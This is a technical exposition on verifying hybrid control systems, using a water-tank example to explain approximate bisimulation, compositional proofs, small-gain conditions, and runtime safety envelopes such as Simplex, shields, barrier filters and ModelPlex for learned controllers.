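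The condition on jumps can substantially reduce the tank's usable height. Suppose a float switch closes the valve instantly at 8.5 m. With a precision of 0.4 m, the abstraction must allow the valve to stay open until 8.9 m, which is outside the shrunken safe set, even though the real water never passes 8.5 m. The proof succeeds only if the switch is at 8.2 m or lower. A precision of 0.4 m therefore reduces the usable height by 0.8 m when the water level triggers the switch.

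Approximate bisimulation can allow a simpler model to be verified in place of the full one. Girard, Julius and Pappas study a robot that moves in a plane under a controller with six modes. The full model has six continuous variables in each mode, and their reachability computation on it did not terminate. They replaced it with a two-variable model that moves at exactly the commanded velocity, and showed that this approximates the robot with precision 0.4. The computation then finished with an exact answer, which proved that the robot stays forever in a ring centred on the origin.

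### The constant-rate tank

In the main example, the water rises or falls at a rate that does not depend on its level. Two copies of that tank that start 0.4 m apart therefore stay 0.4 m apart if they have the same valve position, supply pressure and demand. Girard's first condition then requires *V* to stay at 0.4 or more, while the second requires it to fall towards zero. No function can satisfy both conditions, so the constant-rate tank has no bisimulation function.

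*Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (Girard, Pola and Tabuada, 2008) gives the general criterion. A mode is incrementally stable if any two of its trajectories converge at a rate that depends only on their initial distance. The paper cites a theorem of Angeli's that a mode is incrementally stable if and only if it has a decaying function of this kind.

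Margins still work for the constant-rate tank because the robot proof uses a weaker kind of function that only has to avoid increasing, and a constant gap meets that condition. However, the tank does not reduce errors over time. An initial error of 0.4 m stays at 0.4 m, but an abstraction that introduces a small error at every step will drift away from the plant.

### Finite abstractions on a grid

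Rounding introduces errors of this kind. To build a finite abstraction, Girard, Pola and Tabuada let the mode change only at sampling times τ apart and lay a grid over the states so that every state is within a distance η of a grid point. From each grid point, they compute where the plant would be after time τ and add a transition to every grid point within η of that state.

For a plant like the one with level-dependent outflow, where *V* is simply the distance, the grid has to satisfy

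η ≤ (1 − e^(−λτ)) ε.

In one period, a gap of ε shrinks to e^(−λτ)ε, and rounding then adds at most η. The condition keeps the total at or below ε. With λ = 1, one-second sampling and a precision of 0.4 m, η can be 0.25 m, so 17 points half a metre apart cover the range from 1 to 9 m. With λ = 0.01, the points have to be about 8 mm apart, so the same range needs about 1,000. As λ approaches zero, the number of points grows without limit.

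Rounding errors can add up on the constant-rate tank. If the level rises by 0.23 m each second and the grid points are 10 cm apart, the abstract level rises by only 0.2 m. The gap between the two levels grows by 3 cm every second and passes 0.4 m after 14 seconds. On the same grid, rounding also adds an error of up to 5 cm each second for the tank with level-dependent outflow, but the gap shrinks by 63% between roundings and never exceeds 8 cm.

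Weak convergence also requires a very fine grid in real plants. In Girard and colleagues' example of a voltage converter, λ is 0.014, and the grid has to be 145 times finer than the precision. Their first, deliberately coarse model had a precision of 2.6 for a target region measuring 0.4 by 0.1, which they acknowledge is of no practical use.

If each valve position needs its own function, and one can be up to μ times another, every switch may multiply the bound by μ. The construction then requires the plant to stay in each mode for more than ln μ / λ seconds, which is 0.7 seconds for μ = 2 and λ = 1. A learned controller may switch faster. An envelope could enforce the delay, but the delay would also apply when the fallback needs to act.

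*Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) proved that, for a broad class of plants, incremental stability is sufficient for a finite abstraction of any desired precision. However, incremental stability is not necessary. The sampled constant-rate tank has an exact bisimulation with 163 states because its rates and limits are all multiples of 10 cm, which avoids rounding error.

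An engineer can also use a one-way relation. If the abstract level can rise by either 0.2 or 0.3 m at each step, it can always keep up with a tank that rises by 0.23 m. This can cause false alarms, because the abstraction can also rise by 0.3 m every time. *Approximately symbolic models for a class of continuous-time nonlinear systems* (2019) notes that earlier work had obtained a one-way relation, approximate alternating simulation, without incremental stability. The article's own method replaces incremental stability with a control interface between plant and abstraction. Such an interface would be part of the envelope, like the translator for alternating simulation.

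*S³* (2026), which optimises finite abstractions, defines separate precisions for how closely the abstraction can follow the plant and how closely the plant can follow the abstraction. If the abstraction can follow the plant with zero error, it needs no safety margin, and the error in the other direction limits how far a false alarm can be from real behaviour.

As with exact bisimulation, each added component multiplies the number of states. With 17 grid points per tank, ten tanks need about 2 trillion states. If the precision limits the overall Euclidean distance, each axis also needs a finer grid. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes this exponential growth as the reason researchers turned to barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function that separates the initial states from the unsafe ones and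 typically never increases along a run. It needs no grid, but failing to find one usually doesn't prove that the system is unsafe.

Another response is to abstract each component separately. In *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026) modelled the temperature in connected rooms and found that treating the building as one system stopped working beyond ten rooms. Girard's 2007 note has a theorem for combining bisimulation functions when the components do not amplify each other's deviations too strongly.

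### Estimating sensitivity from simulations

All of these methods start from equations, but Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, consider plants for which engineers have a simulator but no usable equations, such as a car with hundreds of parameters. Their tool, DryVR, estimates how quickly nearby trajectories can separate. It looks for constants *K* and *r* for each mode such that two trajectories that start a distance *d* apart are at most *d* × *K*e^(*rt*) apart at time *t*. Since *r* may be zero or positive, the trajectories need not converge. The constant-rate tank satisfies this bound with *K* = 1 and *r* = 0.

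Taking logarithms turns the search into fitting a straight line. Each pair of simulated trajectories gives a point at each time *t*, whose height is the logarithm of the factor by which the distance between them has grown. The line *rt* + ln *K* has to lie on or above all the points, and a linear program finds the one that is lowest at the end of the time period.

Fan and colleagues state that (1/*e*) ln(1/δ) random samples are enough to ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that the line is wrong in less than a fraction *e* of cases. For *e* = 1% and 99.9% confidence, that is 691 samples. However, their proof treats the line as if they had chosen it before seeing the data. Allowing for the two constants fitted to the samples raises the number to about 920.

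The experiments used far fewer simulations, each with 100 to 10,000 time points. Points from one simulation are not independent, so the formula does not apply directly. Still, when tested on 1,000 fresh simulations, bounds learned from more than 10 simulations held for 96% of the test points, and those learned from more than 20 held for over 99.9%.

DryVR then simulates the plant from selected starting points, widens each run by the learned bound, and checks whether the result touches the unsafe set. In an overtaking scenario, DryVR found the manoeuvre safe when the car in front started at a position between 14 and 16, which took about three and a half minutes on a laptop. When that car started between 4 and 6.5, DryVR found a run that brought the two cars too close together.

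A "safe" verdict is sound only if the learned bound is correct, and the guarantee for that bound is probabilistic, based on the starting states the simulator drew. A learned controller may drive the plant into states that were rare in that sample. DryVR also requires a graph of the permitted mode switches and their time windows, which may be hard to write down for a learned controller.

Samari and colleagues describe two ways to avoid probabilistic guarantees when the plant is not random. One is to sample every cell of a grid and use a bound on how sharply the behaviour can change within a cell. The conclusion is certain if the bound is right, but the number of samples grows exponentially with dimension. The other is to use known structure such as monotonicity. For some kinds of plant, a single sufficiently varied recording is enough.

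### Varying precision and random disturbances

A uniform margin is wasteful when precision matters only near the limits. An error of half a metre is harmless at 5 m, but not at 8.8 m. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) lets the permitted error depend on the state. In one example, a number between 1 and 16 doubles at each step. If the permitted error grows from 0.5 at the lower end to 3 near the upper end, 8 abstract states are enough, whereas a uniform error of 0.5 requires 32. If the number can grow without bound, no uniform error works, but an error proportional to the number does.

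Coppola and colleagues also prove that such abstractions exist for plants whose trajectories do not converge, as long as small initial gaps between trajectories stay small and every run leaves the region within a fixed time. The constant-rate tank meets both conditions if the valve stays open and the rate is fixed, since the water passes 9 m within 80 seconds. But the theorem covers only deterministic systems without inputs, so it does not apply once a controller can open and close the valve.

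On one standard example, their algorithm needed 171 abstract states, compared with 400 for an earlier grid. On another example, an older multi-resolution algorithm took longer than theirs but produced smaller abstractions, with 491 states against 1,431 at the finest setting. Checking the result takes most of the computing time and scales poorly with dimension.

Random disturbances require a different kind of margin, so Saharsh and colleagues supplement the precision ε with a permitted mismatch μ between the inputs and a probability ϱ that a step breaks the match. Each of these three quantities adds up when relations are chained, which lets one compare a noisy plant with a noise-free version and then compare that version with a finite grid.

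The first comparison bounds an average of the distance, which is weaker than a limit on the distance itself. If the root-mean-square gap is 0.1 m, the chance that the gap exceeds 0.4 m at a given moment could be as high as 6%. The probability ϱ applies to each step separately, so with ϱ = 0.001, one step per second and independent failures, the match has a 97% chance of failing at least once in an hour. To keep that chance below 0.1%, ϱ would have to be about 1 in 3.6 million.

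## How proofs about components combine

The relations described so far compare a single model with a simpler one. A plant behind an envelope has several parts that run at once, such as the tank, its valve, a level switch and a controller. Their joint model quickly becomes too large to search, so engineers prefer to abstract each part separately. They then need to know whether the combined abstractions still describe the whole plant.

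### Parallel composition

The parallel composition *P* ∥ *S* is the joint model of two components that run together and share signals. For labelled transition systems, its states are pairs (*p*, *s*), and its steps follow two rules:

- If both components use a label, such as "close", they take a step with that label together or not at all.
- If only one component uses the label, it moves alone and the other stays where it is.

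All components share the labels for elapsed time, because time passes for the tank and the valve together. A joint state is unsafe if either component's state is unsafe.

*P* ≼ *Q* means that *Q* simulates *P*. Compositional proof depends on one property: if *P* and *Q* use the same labels and *P* ≼ *Q*, then *P* ∥ *S* ≼ *Q* ∥ *S* for every component *S*.

To prove this, let *R* be the simulation of *P* by *Q*, and pair (*p*, *s*) with (*q*, *s*) whenever (*p*, *q*) is in *R*. If *P* and *S* move together to (*p*′, *s*′), then *q* has a step with the same label to some *q*′ with (*p*′, *q*′) in *R*. *S* can make the same move, so *Q* ∥ *S* can reach (*q*′, *s*′), which is paired with (*p*′, *s*′). The states also stay paired if *P* moves alone, because *Q* can match the step alone, and if *S* moves alone, because *p* and *q* don't change.

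An engineer can replace all the components by using this property once for each. With half-metre cells, each sampled tank has 18 states, including the two unsafe ones, so three tanks have 5,832 joint states instead of 4.3 million.

Paulo Tabuada, George Pappas and Pedro Lima proved for hybrid control systems that connecting the abstractions of the subsystems gives an abstraction of the connected subsystems. The abstractions must keep whatever information the connection uses. If the inflow to a second tank depends on the level in the first, an abstraction that records only the first tank's valve position leaves out information needed to determine that inflow.

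### Shared levels and forgotten paths

Goran Frehse, Zhi Han and Bruce Krogh, whose tank example this one simplifies, found that the preservation property holds for their labelled transition systems but fails for hybrid automata that share continuous variables. A timed step in such a transition system records its duration and the values of the shared variables at its start and end, but not the path between them, which another component may react to.

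For example, let *P* be a tank whose level rises at exactly 0.2 metres per second while the valve is open. Let *Q* be a model in which the level rises at either 0.1 or 0.3 metres per second and can switch freely between the two rates. In 2 seconds, the level in *P* rises from 5 to 5.4 metres, and *Q* can do the same by spending one second at each rate. *Q* can match a step of any other length by also splitting the time equally, so *P* ≼ *Q*.

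We can add a leak detector *S* that continuously compares the level with a line rising at 0.2 metres per second and permanently closes the valve at the slightest difference. In the real plant *P* ∥ *S*, the level never leaves the line, so the valve stays open and the tank overflows 20 seconds after the level was at 5 m. In *Q* ∥ *S*, the level leaves the line immediately, so the detector closes the valve and the tank never overflows. An engineer who replaced *P* with *Q* in the proof would wrongly conclude that the real plant cannot overflow.

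Frehse, Han and Krogh recover soundness by over-approximating the continuous interaction. They derive a transition system for each automaton and compose those, rather than composing the automata first. The components then have to agree on the level only at the start and end of each step. This allows every behaviour of the real plant, because components that agree along the whole path also agree at its ends. In the example, the detector has a 2-second step from 5 to 5.4 m without an alarm, and *Q* has a step with the same label. The detector and *Q* can take these steps together in the composition, so the overflow shows up in the analysis.

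The over-approximation can cause false alarms because it may now allow two components to have different paths for the same water level. If each path rises at 0.1 to 0.3 metres per second, the two can be up to 10 cm apart in the middle of a one-second step. Comparing the components' levels every tenth of a second reduces this to 1 cm but requires more steps.

### Assume-guarantee rules

Requiring a component's abstraction to be correct in every environment is often too demanding. Suppose a pump feeds the tank. The float switch can prevent an overflow at normal pressure, but if the pressure is too high, the water rises faster than the valve can close. The tank therefore meets its specification only if we assume that the pump keeps the pressure low enough. In assume-guarantee reasoning, we prove each component correct under assumptions like this one, which the other components must meet.

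Let *P*₁ be the pump and *Q*₁ its specification, that the pressure stays normal. Let *P*₂ be the tank with its switch and *Q*₂ the specification that the level never passes 9 m. To keep the rules simple, suppose that all four models use the same labels. Frehse, Han and Krogh give a non-circular rule and a circular one:

| Rule | What to prove | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Non-circular | *P*₁ ≼ *Q*₁ and *Q*₁ ∥ *P*₂ ≼ *Q*₂ | *P*₁ ∥ *P*₂ ≼ *Q*₁ ∥ *Q*₂ |
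| Circular | *P*₁ ∥ *Q*₂ ≼ *Q*₁ and *Q*₁ ∥ *P*₂ ≼ *Q*₂ | the same, if an extra condition holds |

The non-circular rule follows from step-by-step matching. Whenever the real pump and tank take a step, the first premise gives a matching step of *Q*₁, the specified pump. *Q*₁ and the real tank can therefore take that step together, and the second premise gives a matching step of *Q*₂. Neither proof has to consider the real pump and the real tank together.

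The circular rule applies when the pump also depends on the tank. Suppose the pump stands next to the tank, and its pressure regulator fails if the tank overflows onto it. The proof that the pump keeps the pressure normal then assumes that the tank doesn't overflow, and the proof that the tank doesn't overflow assumes that the pressure is normal.

This argument can fail without a further condition. Suppose the real pump and the real tank can take a joint step in which the pressure jumps and the water spills over at the same moment. The specified tank never spills, so the combination of real pump and specified tank lacks this step, and the first premise holds. The specified pump never lets the pressure jump, so the second premise holds too, even though the two real components can still take the step together.

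To match a joint step of *P*₁ and *P*₂, the step-by-step proof must first apply one of the premises, and each premise applies only if the specification it mentions can take that step. When each specification has at most one initial state, and at most one step per label from any state, the proof works if every joint step available to the two real components is also available to at least one of the specifications. If *Q*₂ can take the step, the first premise gives a match in *Q*₁, and the second premise then applies to the tank. In the flooded pump room, neither specification can take the step, so neither premise applies.

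A delay often meets this condition in practice. If the regulator fails only a second after it gets wet, and the tank overflows only after a second of high pressure, one failure has to come before the other. The premise about whichever component would fail first rules out that first failure.

### Components that stop time

A component that blocks time can hide nearly all failures, much as a specification can hide one by blocking a step. Suppose someone adds a timer to the tank. Its clock starts at zero and has the invariant that it is at most 10 seconds, and no jump resets it. All components share the labels for time, so no run of the joint model can last longer than 10 seconds. Starting from 5 m with the valve open, the water reaches at most 8 m, so the level satisfies the requirement in every reachable state even though the valve never closes.

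With a timer that stopped at zero, one could "prove" for any plant every safety property that its initial states satisfy. This is the same mistake as giving the tank an invariant of "level at most 9 m", but it is easier to miss in a composition because the faulty invariant may belong to a component unrelated to the water.

Time can also stop even without an invariant. A controller might switch the valve after 1 second, then after another ½ second, then another ¼, and so on. It always has a next step, but infinitely many switches fit into the first 2 seconds, so the run never gets past that point. A component is non-blocking if it can continue, in time and in steps, whatever inputs arrive.

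Lynch, Segala and Vaandrager (2003), in *Hybrid I/O Automata*, built this requirement into a general theory of hybrid components. They separate what a component controls from what it receives and define a property called receptiveness, which implies that the component does not block the passage of time. Composition also preserves the implementation relation, so engineers can replace a specification in a larger system with a component that implements it.

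Components that each let time advance with some partners can still stop it when combined. Two relays, for example, may each work well with a slow partner but answer each other instantly, exchanging infinitely many signals in zero time. A component is receptive if it never causes time to stop, whatever its environment does. Under certain compatibility conditions, composing receptive components preserves receptiveness, so an engineer can check each component separately for stopped time as well as for safety.

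### Contracts between components

*A Component-based Approach to Hybrid Systems Safety Verification* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, 2016) uses proofs in differential dynamic logic instead of simulation relations. This logic describes programs that mix ordinary assignments with differential equations. Its formula [α]φ means that φ holds in every state the program α can reach.

A component in their method consists of a control program and a set of differential equations. Its interface lists input ports, each with a requirement, and output ports, each with a guarantee. In each round, the component reads its inputs and runs its control program, and then the physical process evolves. The contract is a single formula: if the component starts in a permitted state and every input meets its requirement, then after any number of rounds the component is safe and its outputs meet their guarantees.

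To connect two components, an engineer checks that each output's guarantee implies the requirement on the input it feeds. A controller that requests speeds from 0 to 70 can drive an actuator that accepts 0 to 100, but if the ranges were swapped, the controller could request speeds the actuator does not accept. Müller and colleagues prove that if every contract holds and every connection passes this check, the composite satisfies all the contracts.

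One example is a cruise control. The controller picks a target speed, and the actuator sets the acceleration to the difference between the target and current speeds, divided by the length of a control cycle. The speed therefore can't reach the target before the end of the cycle, and never overshoots it. The actuator also reports the current speed back to the controller, so each component's guarantees depend on the other's. The proof avoids circular reasoning by proceeding one round at a time. Each contract also covers zero rounds, so all guarantees hold at the start, and the components then pass on only values that meet them.

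The theorem also covers every order in which the control programs might run within a round. With five components there are 120 orders, and a proof about the whole system would have to treat each one. If someone replaces the controller, only the new controller's contract and its connections need checking. In the example, the controller's program may choose any permitted target within a set amount of the current speed, so the proof does not depend on how it chooses.

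These contracts can hold even if time stops. The formula [α]φ holds trivially if α has no runs, and a failed test in a control program ends the run. In the composite, the physical processes must all stop as soon as one component reaches the limit of its permitted region.

The method also assumes that signals between components arrive instantly and without loss, although a separate component can model a delay or a measurement error. Components may not act on each other physically, so robots may drive side by side but not push each other. Two tanks joined by a pipe would have to count as one component, because the water in each tank pushes on the water in the other.

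Later work in the same logic covers components that communicate while they run. *Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (2023) describes its method for verifying such systems as the first truly compositional one. Each proof states what a component assumes about incoming messages and what it commits to in return. *Complete Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (2024) shows that the rules are complete relative to the underlying logic, so a missing rule about parallel behaviour never prevents a true statement from being proved. It concludes that reasoning about parallel hybrid systems is exactly as hard as reasoning about hybrid, continuous or discrete ones. Completeness concerns only what the rules can prove in principle, and a particular proof may still be long.

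### The small-gain condition

Approximate relations, unlike exact ones, allow errors to spread between components. If an abstraction of one tank is off by 5 cm, the neighbouring tank receives a slightly wrong inflow, so its level is off too, and that error feeds back to the first tank through the pipe. The composition theorem in Girard's 2007 note gives a condition under which the errors stay bounded.

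Take two tanks that feed each other, with illustrative numbers and levels in metres:

d*h*₁/d*t* = −*h*₁ + 0.3*h*₂ + 0.4*u*₁

d*h*₂/d*t* = −*h*₂ + 0.36*h*₁ + 0.48*u*₂

For each tank, the distance between two levels is a bisimulation function, apart from the corner at zero. Each tank's inputs are now its own command and the other tank's level. The decay rates are λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, and the input gains are γ₁ = √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0.6.

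Now compare two runs of the pair. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the functions for the two tanks, and let *D* be the largest difference between the commands in the two runs. Since the gap between the levels in one tank acts as an input difference for the other,

d*V*₁/d*t* ≤ −λ₁*V*₁ + γ₁*V*₂ + γ₁*D*

d*V*₂/d*t* ≤ −λ₂*V*₂ + γ₂*V*₁ + γ₂*D*.

Adding the two lines and putting in the numbers gives

d(*V*₁ + *V*₂)/d*t* ≤ −0.4*V*₁ − 0.5*V*₂ + 1.1*D* ≤ −0.4(*V*₁ + *V*₂) + 1.1*D*.

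So *V*₁ + *V*₂ is a bisimulation function for the pair, with a joint decay rate of 0.4 and a joint gain of 1.1. By the trajectory bound for a single system, a command difference of 0.1 leaves the runs at most 1.1/0.4 × 0.1 = 0.275 m apart once the initial gap has died out. With this distance as the safety margin, the abstract levels would have to stay between 1.275 and 8.725 m.

Coupling greatly increases the bound, which would be 0.05 m for the first tank on its own. The theorem also overestimates this effect. Solving the two equations for a constant command difference of 0.1 gives a final gap of less than 0.07 m, about a quarter of the bound. Much of the excess comes from using one gain for both the pipe and the command.

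Simple addition doesn't always work. If λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, γ₁ = 0.4 and γ₂ = 1.5, the coefficient of *V*₁ in the sum becomes positive. Girard therefore allows weights and looks for a function α₁*V*₁ + α₂*V*₂. Both coefficients are negative if α₁λ₁ > α₂γ₂ and α₂λ₂ > α₁γ₁, which means that the ratio α₁/α₂ has to lie between γ₂/λ₁ and λ₂/γ₁. Such a ratio exists exactly when

γ₁γ₂ / (λ₁λ₂) < 1.

This is the small-gain condition, which limits how much a deviation can grow on one trip around the loop. The weights must also be at least 1 so that the joint function is never smaller than the distance, but scaling both up achieves this. In the case where simple addition failed, the product is 0.6, and the weights 2 and 1 give a joint decay rate of 0.2 and a joint gain of 2.3. A command difference of 0.1 then gives a bound of 1.15 m, which is valid but takes up more than a quarter of the tank's usable height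 at the two ends.

If the decay rates are 1 and both gains are 1.2, the product is 1.44 and the small-gain theorem does not apply. The coupled plant may or may not amplify errors in this case. If the whole gain comes from the pipe, equal gaps in the two tanks grow by about 20% per second. But if each tank has a coefficient of 0.72 for the other's level and 0.96 for its own command, the gain is also 1.2, and the gaps still shrink.

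### Networks of many components

*Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems* (Rungger and Zamani, 2015) extends the theorem to any number of components and compares it with assume-guarantee reasoning. Assume-guarantee reasoning needs no extra condition when its assumptions are not circular, and the small-gain condition always holds when there is no feedback between components. A chain of tanks, each draining into the next, therefore poses no problem for either method.

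When there is feedback, the condition roughly requires the gains around every loop to multiply to less than one. If all the gains are linear, engineers can test a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the influence of component *j* on component *i*, divided by the decay rate of *j*. The theorem applies if the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below one. For the two tanks above, the spectral radius is the square root of 0.3, or about 0.55.

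The matrix test detects effects that are easy to miss when checking loops by hand. Suppose each of three tanks has a decay rate of 1 and receives 0.6 times the deviation of each of the other two. Every loop between two tanks has a product of 0.36, and every loop through all three has a product of 0.216, both below 1. But the spectral radius is 1.2 because the influences of the two neighbours add up, so equal gaps in the three tanks grow.

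Like alternating simulation, Rungger and Zamani's relation requires only that some suitable plant command exists, so it does not cover every command a learned controller might send.

Swikir and Zamani apply a related condition to finite abstractions in *Compositional Synthesis of Finite Abstractions for Networks of Systems* (2018). They measure the joint error by the largest component error instead of the sum used in earlier methods, so the bound need not grow with the size of the network. One of their examples is a circular building with 1,000 heated rooms, where each room exchanges heat with its two neighbours and must stay between 19 and 21 °C. Computing a room's abstraction took 0.048 seconds, and finding its controller took 0.001 seconds.

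Each room's controller relies on the neighbouring rooms staying within their own limits, so the reasoning is circular. The argument still works because a room's next temperature depends on its neighbours' current temperatures, not their next ones. If all the rooms are within limits now, each controller keeps its own room within limits at the next step.

With a grid of 0.01 °C, Swikir and Zamani's formula gives an error bound of about 0.02 °C for any number of rooms. However, the calculation uses 0.45 as the neighbours' total influence, although each of the two neighbours contributes 0.45. With the total of 0.9, the same method can guarantee only a bound of about 0.22 °C. This bound still doesn't depend on the number of rooms, but it takes up more of the 2 °C comfort zone.

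Saharsh and colleagues compose components in a way that lets the signal a component receives differ from its neighbour's output by a fixed amount. This is useful when each component has its own grid, because one component's rounded output may not be a value on the other's grid. Earlier methods for random disturbances typically gave one-way relations, whereas theirs gives a bisimulation.

Small-gain theorems that start from bisimulation functions do not help with the constant-rate tank, because it has no bisimulation function. Swikir and Zamani point to other methods that need neither stability nor a limit on the gains, including the one in *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models*. These methods produce one-way abstractions, which are enough for a safety proof.

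## What a safety envelope must guarantee

Before accepting a proposed command, an envelope must confirm that the plant will stay safe until the next check, not just that it is safe now, because the command keeps acting until then.

### When a command may pass

An envelope may admit a command if two conditions hold for every way in which the plant could respond:

1. The plant stays in the safe set until the next check.
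2. At the next check, the plant is in the recoverable set, so the fallback can still keep it safe from then on.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) states this in reverse, as a rule for when the fallback must take over.

A plant that starts in a recoverable state then stays safe indefinitely. If the envelope admits a command, the two conditions keep the plant safe and leave it recoverable at the next check. If the envelope refuses, the fallback acts and keeps the plant safe. The plant is still recoverable at the next check, because the fallback could simply carry on from there. (This assumes that the fallback's command depends only on the current state. If the fallback uses a timer, the timer's reading has to count as part of the state.)

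### The tank's envelope

The tank's fallback can simply check the level once a second, closing the valve if the level is 5 m or more and opening it otherwise. From any level between 1 m and 9 m, this moves the water towards 5 m without crossing either limit. The recoverable set at the moment of a check is therefore the whole safe range.

In one second, "open" can raise the water by up to 0.3 m and "close" can lower it by up to 0.2 m. This gives an envelope with three rules:

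- at 8.7 m or more, the valve closes;
- at 1.2 m or less, the valve opens;
- in between, the learned controller decides.

The admission condition would still allow "open" at exactly 8.7 m and "close" at exactly 1.2 m, so the envelope is slightly stricter than necessary at those two levels.

| Level at a check | Valve for the next second | Level at the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.2 m | open | 1.1 to 1.5 m |
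| between 1.2 and 8.7 m | open | above 1.3 m, below 9 m |
| between 1.2 and 8.7 m | closed | above 1 m, below 8.6 m |
| 8.7 to 9 m | closed | 8.5 to 8.9 m |

The proof is by induction on the checks. The level starts between 1 m and 9 m. If it is in that range at one check, one of the four rows of the table applies, and in every row the level is still in the range at the next check. Between checks the level moves in only one direction, so it stays between its values at the two checks. The level therefore never leaves the range, whichever command the learned controller chooses in the middle rows. If the controller crashes and sends nothing, the valve stays where it is, which the table also covers.

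If the envelope checks every *T* seconds, its upper threshold is 9 − 0.3*T* metres and its lower threshold is 1 + 0.2*T* metres. With checks every 5 seconds, the learned controller operates between 2 m and 7.5 m. At 16 seconds the thresholds meet at 4.2 m, leaving no range in which the learned controller can operate.

They also depend on how quickly the valve responds. If it took one second, the highest recoverable level with the valve open would be 8.7 m. The envelope would have to refuse a further "open" above 8.4 m so that the level would still be recoverable a second later. Similarly, with the valve closed, it would have to refuse a further "close" below 1.4 m.

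### Four ways to build an envelope

Engineers have developed several kinds of envelope, which divide the work differently between design and operation.

| Design | Computed in advance | Computed at each check | Response to a bad command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex architecture | the fallback's recoverable set | whether the plant will still be in that set | the fallback takes over until a return condition holds |
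| Shield | the permitted commands in each state of a finite model | the current state's entry in the table | the shield replaces it, or never offers it |
| Barrier filter | a function that is positive inside the limits | the permitted command closest to the proposed one | the filter alters it as little as possible |
| Monitor derived from a proof | a safety proof and a test that follows from it | whether the command and the plant's last movement fit the model | the fallback takes over |

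*The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes a method for installing a new controller while the plant is running. The paper demonstrates the method on equipment for plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, which coats surfaces with thin films. The new controller runs the plant, a simpler one serves as the fallback, and a decision module switches between them. The arrangement suits learned controllers because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, its purpose is to limit the controller's authority, which does not require making the controller itself verifiable.

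The safety guarantee usually depends on verifying the fallback controller in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by verifying at run time instead.

A shield comes from a game on a finite model, in which one player picks commands and the other picks outcomes. For each state, a program deletes every command that could have an unsafe outcome. It then treats any state with no commands left as unsafe and repeats the process until nothing changes. For the tank with half-metre cells, the program deletes "open" from the top cell and "close" from the bottom cell, then stops. With the slow valve, it would need another round because the states just below 9 m with the valve open would first be marked unsafe.

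Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguish pre-emptive shields, which offer the controller only the permitted commands, from post-posed shields, which correct a command after the controller proposes it. Both are only as reliable as the finite model of the plant. A feedback refinement relation links the plant to the model by guaranteeing that the model includes every outcome of the command actually sent.

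**Barrier filters.** Suppose the tank's valve could open partway, so that the controller could choose the rate *u* at which the water rises, up to 0.3 metres per second. (For simplicity, this ignores variations in pressure and demand.) The function *b* = 9 − *h* is positive below the upper limit and shrinks at rate *u*. A filter based on a control barrier function requires

d*b*/d*t* ≥ −*kb*, which here means *u* ≤ *k*(9 − *h*).

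The remaining gap can then shrink by at most a fixed proportion per second, so it never reaches zero. With *k* = 1 per second, the filter does not change a command of 0.3 up to 8.7 m, and cuts it to 0.1 at 8.9 m. A second barrier, *h* − 1, enforces the lower limit. In plants with several inputs, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the proposed one.

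Gao and colleagues warn that a guarantee in continuous time may not hold for a controller that acts at intervals. With *k* = 2, for instance, the filter allows the water to rise at 0.2 metres per second when the level is 8.9 m. If the valve holds that setting for a full second, the water reaches 9.1 m. The optimisation can also find no permitted command when the actuator's range is limited, so the filter needs a fallback for that case too.

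**Monitors derived from a proof.** Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, also use a water tank as their running example. Their controller can choose any flow *f*, and runs at least once every ε seconds. The level *x* must not exceed *m*, so the model admits a flow only if

*f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε.

With a limit of 9 m and a check every second, this allows a rise of 0.3 metres per second at levels up to exactly 8.7 m, the same threshold as before. Their lower limit needs no such test because it is an empty tank, but a lower limit of 1 m would need one.

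Mitsch and Platzer first prove in differential dynamic logic that every run of the model is safe. Their method then derives the condition that two successive measurements must satisfy for some run of the model to lead from one to the other. That condition becomes the monitor, which the theorem prover KeYmaera X produces automatically with a proof of its correctness. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that, unlike a Simplex monitor, such a monitor checks compliance with the whole model, including the physics.

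For example, suppose the valve is open and the water rises from 5 m to 5.4 m in a second. No limit is near, so a Simplex envelope would not act. But the model allows a rise of at most 0.3 m, so the safety proof no longer applies to this tank, and a ModelPlex monitor would call the fallback.

The fallback can guarantee safety only if there is a limit to how far the plant can depart from its model. If water rises at 0.4 metres per second, a level just below 8.7 m could reach almost 9.1 m before the next check. If engineers know that the rate can exceed its bound by at most 0.1 metres per second, they can lower the threshold to 8.6 m. Without such a limit, Mitsch and Platzer promise only early detection and a best effort to reduce the danger.

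### Barrier-based Simplex on a microgrid

The hardest part of building a Simplex architecture is usually finding a switching rule that a computer can evaluate in time. In 2022, Damare and colleagues derived one from a barrier certificate for the fallback. Their certificate is a function *B* of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state, and every state where it is positive is recoverable. (They call it *h*, which here stands for the water level.)

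At each check, the decision module predicts the value of *B* one control period ahead, using a Taylor polynomial that includes the effect of the proposed command. It subtracts a bound on the polynomial's error and calls the fallback if the result is zero or less. The error bound holds only within a certain range of states, so the module also calls the fallback if the plant could leave that range before the next check. Evaluating a polynomial takes much less computation than finding all the states the plant could reach.

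The proof that this rule is sound has a gap. The polynomial gives the value at the end of the period, but the proof uses it as a lower bound for the whole period. That fails if *B* dips below zero and recovers before the next check. This cannot happen with the tank, whose level moves in one direction between checks, but it might with a voltage. Using the polynomial's lowest value over the period would fix the proof.

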